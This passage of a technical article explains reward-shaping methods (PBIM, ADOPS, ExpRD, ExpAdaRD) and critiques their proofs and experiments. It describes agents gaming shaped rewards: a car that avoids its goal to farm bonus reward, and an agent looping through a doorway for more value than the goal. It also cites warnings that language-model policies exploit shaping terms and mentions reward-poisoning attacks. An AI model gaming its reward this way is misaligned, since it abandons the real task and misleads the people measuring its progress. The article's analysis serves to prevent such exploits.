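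ReLara and SASR do not settle the invariance question either. ReLara's second agent learns from the extrinsic reward alone, which offers the same kind of reassurance as ExploRS, but Ma and colleagues say they have no formal proof that the whole system converges. SASR adds a state's estimated success rate directly to the reward, so in principle an agent could collect more reward by staying in a promising state, as it could with the careless bonus in the corridor.

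*SLOPE* (2026) reports a related result for two other forms of shaping that encourage exploration. Both worked reasonably well when a simulated robot had to poke a cube, but did much worse as the tasks grew more complex.

### Bonuses that keep the best policies

PBIM, a method by Forbes and colleagues, uses exploration bonuses without changing the optimal policies. It gives the bonuses as usual, then subtracts their total at the end of the episode, adjusted for discounting. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of its first two steps, the discounted bonuses add up to 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. On the third and last step, PBIM subtracts 1.9 / 0.81, or about 2.35, which discounts to 1.9. The discounted total is then zero on every run, so the bonuses can't change which policy is best. The proof requires that a bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions. Both added parts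 of ExploRS seem to meet this condition, so PBIM could in principle convert them too.

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in a grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With the strongest bonus, the ordinary method took 6.07 million steps to converge and then needed 62.0 steps per episode. A version of PBIM that also subtracts the average bonus at each step converged after 1.26 million steps and then needed 51.2 per episode. With the weakest bonus, the ordinary method converged slightly sooner, after 1.46 million steps compared with 1.67 million for this version of PBIM.

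PBIM breaks down in long episodes. After 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, it has to multiply the first bonus by about 23,000 before subtracting it. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that PBIM never earned any extrinsic reward in Montezuma's Revenge. They also tried Generalized Reward Matching, a broader method from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) that can subtract each bonus sooner. Even with a delay of one step, it scored significantly below the ordinary bonus.

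Their own method, ADOPS, adjusts a bonus only when it would change whether an action looks better or worse than the agent's current policy. It estimates extrinsic and bonus returns separately. If an action is worse than the current policy on extrinsic return but the bonus makes it look better, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to prevent this. A version that phases in the correction during training beat the unadjusted bonus in Montezuma's Revenge over 20 runs each (p = 0.038). The proof that ADOPS keeps the optimal policies assumes accurate value estimates, which an agent lacks early in training.

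Lidayan and colleagues instead make the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced so far. They prove that if this potential never falls and has an upper limit, any policy that is optimal under the shaped reward will eventually be nearly optimal for the task. They show the difference with a car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. When they rewarded the car for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the extra reward. When they used the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, it learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping.

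The same idea offers a remedy for the "noisy TV". Part of the bonus can depend on the best accuracy the agent's predictions have reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching random pictures can't raise that accuracy indefinitely.

The theorem does not cover the ExploRS bonus, because the bonus's running total has no upper limit. For example, 10,000 visits to a single state earn a total bonus of about 200. The theorem would cover a potential equal to the number of different groups visited, which could never exceed 110 in LineK.

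## What makes a reward function informative

An ExploRS agent has to work out its own rewards. In ExpRD and ExpAdaRD, a teacher who already knows a good policy designs the rewards for a learner, which may be a program or a person.

Many different rewards lead to the same final policy, so the teacher needs a way to tell which one the learner will learn from fastest. Informativeness measures how much a reward function helps a learner acquire the desired behaviour. In the thesis, Devidze compares six kinds of reward design by their informativeness, their invariance and how easily people can interpret them, and finds that none has all three properties. A reward given only at the goal preserves the best behaviour and is easy to interpret, but learning from it is slow. Hand-made rewards for subgoals, such as reaching a doorway, are informative and easy to interpret but can change which behaviour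 is best. Potentials built from the optimal values are informative and preserve the best behaviour, but they produce too many rewards for a person to check easily.

### Informativeness at several horizons

In the ExpRD paper, Devidze and colleagues measure how clearly a reward separates good actions from bad ones for learners who look ahead by different distances. The h-step value Qh(s, a) is the discounted reward that the learner collects from action a and the h steps after it, if it follows the target policy from then on. The h-step gap compares the target policy's action with another one:

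δh(s, a) = Qh(s, target action) − Qh(s, a)

With h = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With no limit on h, the gap under the extrinsic reward is the return the agent loses by taking the action, which equals the action's advantage under the optimal policy with the sign reversed. In the three-state corridor, the loss from taking "left" is 0.081 at s1, 0.171 at s2 and 0.19 at s3.

The criterion adds up how far the gaps fall short of the true costs:

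I(R) = − Σ max(0, true cost of a in s − δh(s, a))

The sum covers all states, all non-optimal actions and a chosen set of horizons. The highest possible score is 0, and a reward function gets it if every non-optimal action looks at least as bad as it really is at every chosen horizon.

In the corridor under the extrinsic reward, a learner with horizon 0 considers only the immediate reward, so it can't distinguish "left" from "right" at s1 or s2, and the shortfall is 0.081 + 0.171. With horizon 1, the learner can reach the goal from s2 but not from s1, which adds another 0.081. With horizon 2, it can reach the goal from every state, so the shortfall is 0. The total score is the negative sum of these shortfalls, −0.333.

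Potential-based shaping with the optimal values gets the highest score, 0, but it requires rewards in all three states. Under this shaping, "right" has a reward of 0 in every state, so following the target policy for more steps adds no reward. The gap for "left" therefore equals the return lost by choosing it, whatever the horizon.

### Limiting the number of rewarded states

ExpRD lets the teacher reward the goal and at most B other states. When B = 1, the best extra state in the corridor is s2. One suitable reward function gives 0.1 for "right" and −0.1 for "left" at s2, and 1 for "right" and −0.1 for "left" at s3. The only shortfall is then at s1, where both immediate rewards are still 0. Choosing s1 instead would leave a shortfall of at least 0.171 at s2.

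| Reward | States with a reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic | s3 | −0.333 |
| One extra state | s2, s3 | −0.081 |
| Potential-based, optimal values | s1, s2, s3 | 0 |

A high score does not guarantee invariance, so ExpRD requires every reward it considers to satisfy the weaker form. Over the full run, each non-optimal action must be worse than the target action by at least the smallest true loss in that state. "Left" at s3 therefore needs a penalty. Without one, the new reward at s2 would make turning back from s3 only 0.10 worse than the target action, short of the required 0.19. The penalty raises the difference to 0.20.

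Once the teacher has chosen the states, finding the best rewards for them is a concave optimization problem with linear constraints, which standard software solves efficiently. Choosing the states is harder because 48 candidates and a budget of five give about 1.7 million combinations. ExpRD therefore adds one state at a time, always the one that improves the score most, and examines only 230 combinations. Devidze and colleagues prove that, under technical assumptions and with a slightly modified score, this greedy method achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible improvement. The teacher can also specify the subgoals in advance and have the program choose only the rewards.

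### How hand-made subgoals failed

Devidze and colleagues tested ExpRD in a version of Room with 49 cells. The agent earns a reward of 10 for taking "right" at the goal, which ends the episode. Its moves go wrong at random 10% of the time. They trained a Q-learning agent on each reward function and averaged the results over 40 runs.

To make the reward by hand, the researchers scored the cells by importance, with higher scores for room entrances, and picked the top five. In each of these cells, the optimal action earned a reward of 1 and every other action earned −1. The agent learned poor behaviour even though each reward favoured the right action.

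A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the agent goes through a doorway for a reward of 1, steps back from a cell that carries no reward, and repeats this. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, and ignoring random slips, the loop is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3, while the goal is worth at most 10, even to an agent standing on it. The hand-made reward penalises a wrong move only in the five chosen cells, so the agent can avoid the penalty by making its wrong move in the neighbouring cell.

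ExpRD fixed the problem with the same five subgoals by choosing rewards that satisfied the invariance constraint. So the problem was caused by the amounts of the rewards, not by their placement at the doorways. When ExpRD also chose the cells, it needed only three to reach about the same performance.

The method also worked in an early version of LineK with a single kind of key, where the agent could not learn at all from the extrinsic reward. Devidze and colleagues divided the line into 20 segments and designed rewards for 40 groups, two per segment, depending on whether the agent had the key. With only five extra groups rewarded, the agent learned much faster. ExpRD assigned a high reward to picking up the key, even though the key was not specified as a subgoal.

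### A criterion that follows the learner

ExpRD sets the rewards once, before training starts. But a learner that always goes the right way at one doorway but not at another needs help only at the second. In the ExpAdaRD paper, Devidze and colleagues therefore define a reward's informativeness by how good the learner's policy will be after one update with that reward.

The policy's score is the average of the teacher's advantages for the actions that the learner would choose in the states that the target policy visits. The teacher's advantage for an action measures how much better that action is than following the target policy, under the extrinsic reward. If the target policy is optimal, the score is never above 0, and it reaches 0 when the learner chooses only optimal actions in those states.

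Measuring this directly would mean simulating the learner's update for every candidate reward. The derivation avoids this with the same imaginary learner as ExploRS. The reward's effect on the policy is the same in both methods. To judge the policy's effect on performance, ExploRS uses the agent's own returns, whereas ExpAdaRD uses the teacher's advantages. With the learner looking only at immediate rewards, the criterion becomes

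I(R) = Σs w(s) Σa π(a|s)² · [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] · [R(s, a) − R̄(s)]

Here π is the learner's current policy, A is the teacher's advantage, and Ā and R̄ are averages over actions drawn from π in state s. The weight w(s) is how often the target policy visits s times how often the learner does. A reward function scores well if it gives larger rewards to actions whose advantage is above the learner's average.

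The teacher's advantages are available from the start, so ExpAdaRD, unlike the learned part of ExploRS, does not have to wait for a first success.

Consider one state with a weight of 1 and two actions. The teacher's advantages are 0 for the right action and −0.2 for the wrong one, and the rewards are +1 and −1. If the learner chooses evenly, the average advantage is −0.1 and the average reward is 0. The criterion is

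0.5² × 0.1 × 1 + 0.5² × (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.05

If the learner already picks the right action 90% of the time, the averages are −0.02 and 0.8, and the criterion is

0.9² × 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.1² × (−0.18) × (−1.8) = 0.00648

The same reward is therefore nearly eight times less informative for this learner, who has little left to learn here.

But the value is also 0.00648 for a learner who picks the wrong action 90% of the time. For two actions and these rewards, the criterion is 0.8p²(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the right action, so swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change it. A softmax learner that is nearly sure of its choice changes slowly whether the choice is right or wrong. The criterion measures how much the next update can achieve, not how much help the learner needs. This makes no difference if the teacher can set each state's rewards separately. But when several states have to share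 a reward, the states where the learner is undecided count most, and a state where it is confidently wrong may have little influence on the reward.

The two criteria also treat large rewards differently. ExpRD's score stops rising once a gap exceeds the true loss in value. ExpAdaRD's score doubles if all the rewards double, so the teacher has to set a maximum reward.

### The convergence theorem

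Devidze and colleagues prove that a learner guided by this criterion reaches the target behaviour in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, however many states the task has. In each round, the teacher designs a reward and the learner updates its policy.

The theorem assumes an ideal setting in which the target policy is optimal and the teacher can assign any reward up to the maximum to any action in any state, with no limit on the number of rewarded states and no invariance constraint. In each round, the learner has access to the current reward for every action in every state and takes the action with the highest reward, breaking ties at random.

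The learner starts by choosing all actions with equal probability. The teacher gives the maximum reward to actions above the learner's average and the maximum penalty to those below it. The learner drops the penalised actions, which raises its average, so another action falls below it in the next round. At worst, each round removes only one action, so the process takes at most three rounds in Room, which has four actions.

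The written proof has a gap. Once the learner drops an action, π(a|s) is 0 and the action's reward no longer affects the criterion. The proof's formula gives that action the maximum reward, but the proof then assumes it is still penalised. With three actions whose advantages are 0, −0.1 and −0.5, the learner drops the worst action in the first round and the middle one in the second. The formula now rewards the worst action again, so the learner brings it back, and from then on it alternates between the two bad actions and never settles on the best one. Requiring the teacher to keep penalising dropped actions fixes this. The proof also needs every state to have a positive weight, since states that either policy never visits don't affect the criterion.

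Even with these repairs, the theorem shows little about the benefit of adapting. In the same setting, a teacher could give the maximum reward to the best action and the maximum penalty to all others, and the learner would finish in one round. Adapting can help only when constraints prevent the teacher from doing this, and the theorem doesn't include such constraints.

### Tests with different learners

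The experiments do constrain the reward function. In Room, Devidze and colleagues divided the grid into nine blocks and the goal cell, and allowed one reward per action in each, so 40 numbers defined it. In LineK, now a chain of separate positions, a small decision tree sorted the states into five groups, which left 15 numbers. Every designed reward also had to meet the invariance condition on advantages.

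They compared ExpAdaRD with the extrinsic reward, with ExpRD and with a reward that only had to satisfy the constraints. One test used a single learner that started with random moves. Another used five learners with different bad habits. In Room, these learners had a 50% chance of choosing a poor action at various openings between rooms. In LineK, the chance was 70% in various states.

Learning was fastest with ExpAdaRD in both tasks, averaged over 40 runs in Room and 30 in LineK. In Room, its lead was larger with the five different learners, as one would expect if adapting to the learner was the cause. The comparison with the constraints-only reward also shows that learning can be slow even when the reward is safe. The results are again learning curves without a table of scores.

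Devidze and colleagues warn that changing the rewards during training could make learning unstable, and say that there is little theory about when this happens. They normally changed the reward every 5 episodes, as in ExploRS. When they changed it every 100 or 1,000 episodes instead, the results varied less and overall performance did not suffer, so the teacher did not have to update the reward often to suit the learner in these small tasks.

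### Why a teacher who knows the answer would design rewards

A teacher who has an optimal policy could copy it into the agent, without any rewards or training. This objection is hard to answer for the experiments, because the teacher in every test of ExpRD and ExpAdaRD had first worked out an optimal policy, and the learning curves do not include the computation this took. In the thesis, Devidze accepts that such knowledge is often unavailable.

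The group's main reply is that nobody can copy a policy into a person. The papers mention educational games, virtual-reality training and block-based programming exercises, where a beginner might need a few well-placed rewards on the way to a solution. This is a good reason for sparse and readable rewards, but all the learners in the experiments were programs. ExpAdaRD would also need to know how likely a student is to choose each action in each state. A program's policy gives these probabilities directly, but a teacher would have to estimate them from a limited number of the student's attempts.

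Readable rewards may also help people check what an agent is learning. In a reward-poisoning attack, someone slightly alters the rewards so that the agent adopts a policy the attacker chose. ExpRD builds on optimization methods that researchers, including Singla and Devidze, developed to study these attacks. Devidze and colleagues argue that sparse, structured rewards are easier to debug and verify. However, the number of rewarded states is only a stand-in for readability, and the ExpRD experiments did not test whether people found the rewards easier to check.

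Devidze and colleagues also say that the target policy need not be optimal, as long as choosing the action with the highest advantage over that policy in every state gives nearly optimal behaviour. In the corridor, even a target policy that chooses left or right with equal probability at every step is good enough. States closer to the goal are still worth more under this policy, so "right" has the higher advantage everywhere and the teacher's ratings lead the learner to the goal.

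When the learner is a program, this is the best answer to the objection, because copying the target policy would give a much worse result than teaching from it. But the teacher still needs accurate advantages, which are hard to estimate in a large task if the target policy rarely reaches the goal. The condition on advantages also guarantees invariance only if the target is optimal. All the experiments used optimal targets, so the claim remains untested.

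### Larger tasks and later work

ExpRD checks its constraints for every state and action. In the 49-cell Room, this means 196 possible rewards and roughly a thousand constraints, and both numbers grow with the size of the task. Grouping similar states helps, and Devidze and colleagues show that the resulting policy is nearly optimal if the groups meet certain conditions. They also propose future work on avoiding the full list of constraints.

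Larger systems still need such a check. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, warns that every added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit. A language model can produce too many different texts for anyone to list a constraint for each.

A later paper, *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025), studies curricula for agents that have to respect a limit over a whole run, and applies them to shortening the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. A curriculum changes the conditions of training step by step, whereas ExpRD and ExpAdaRD change the reward.
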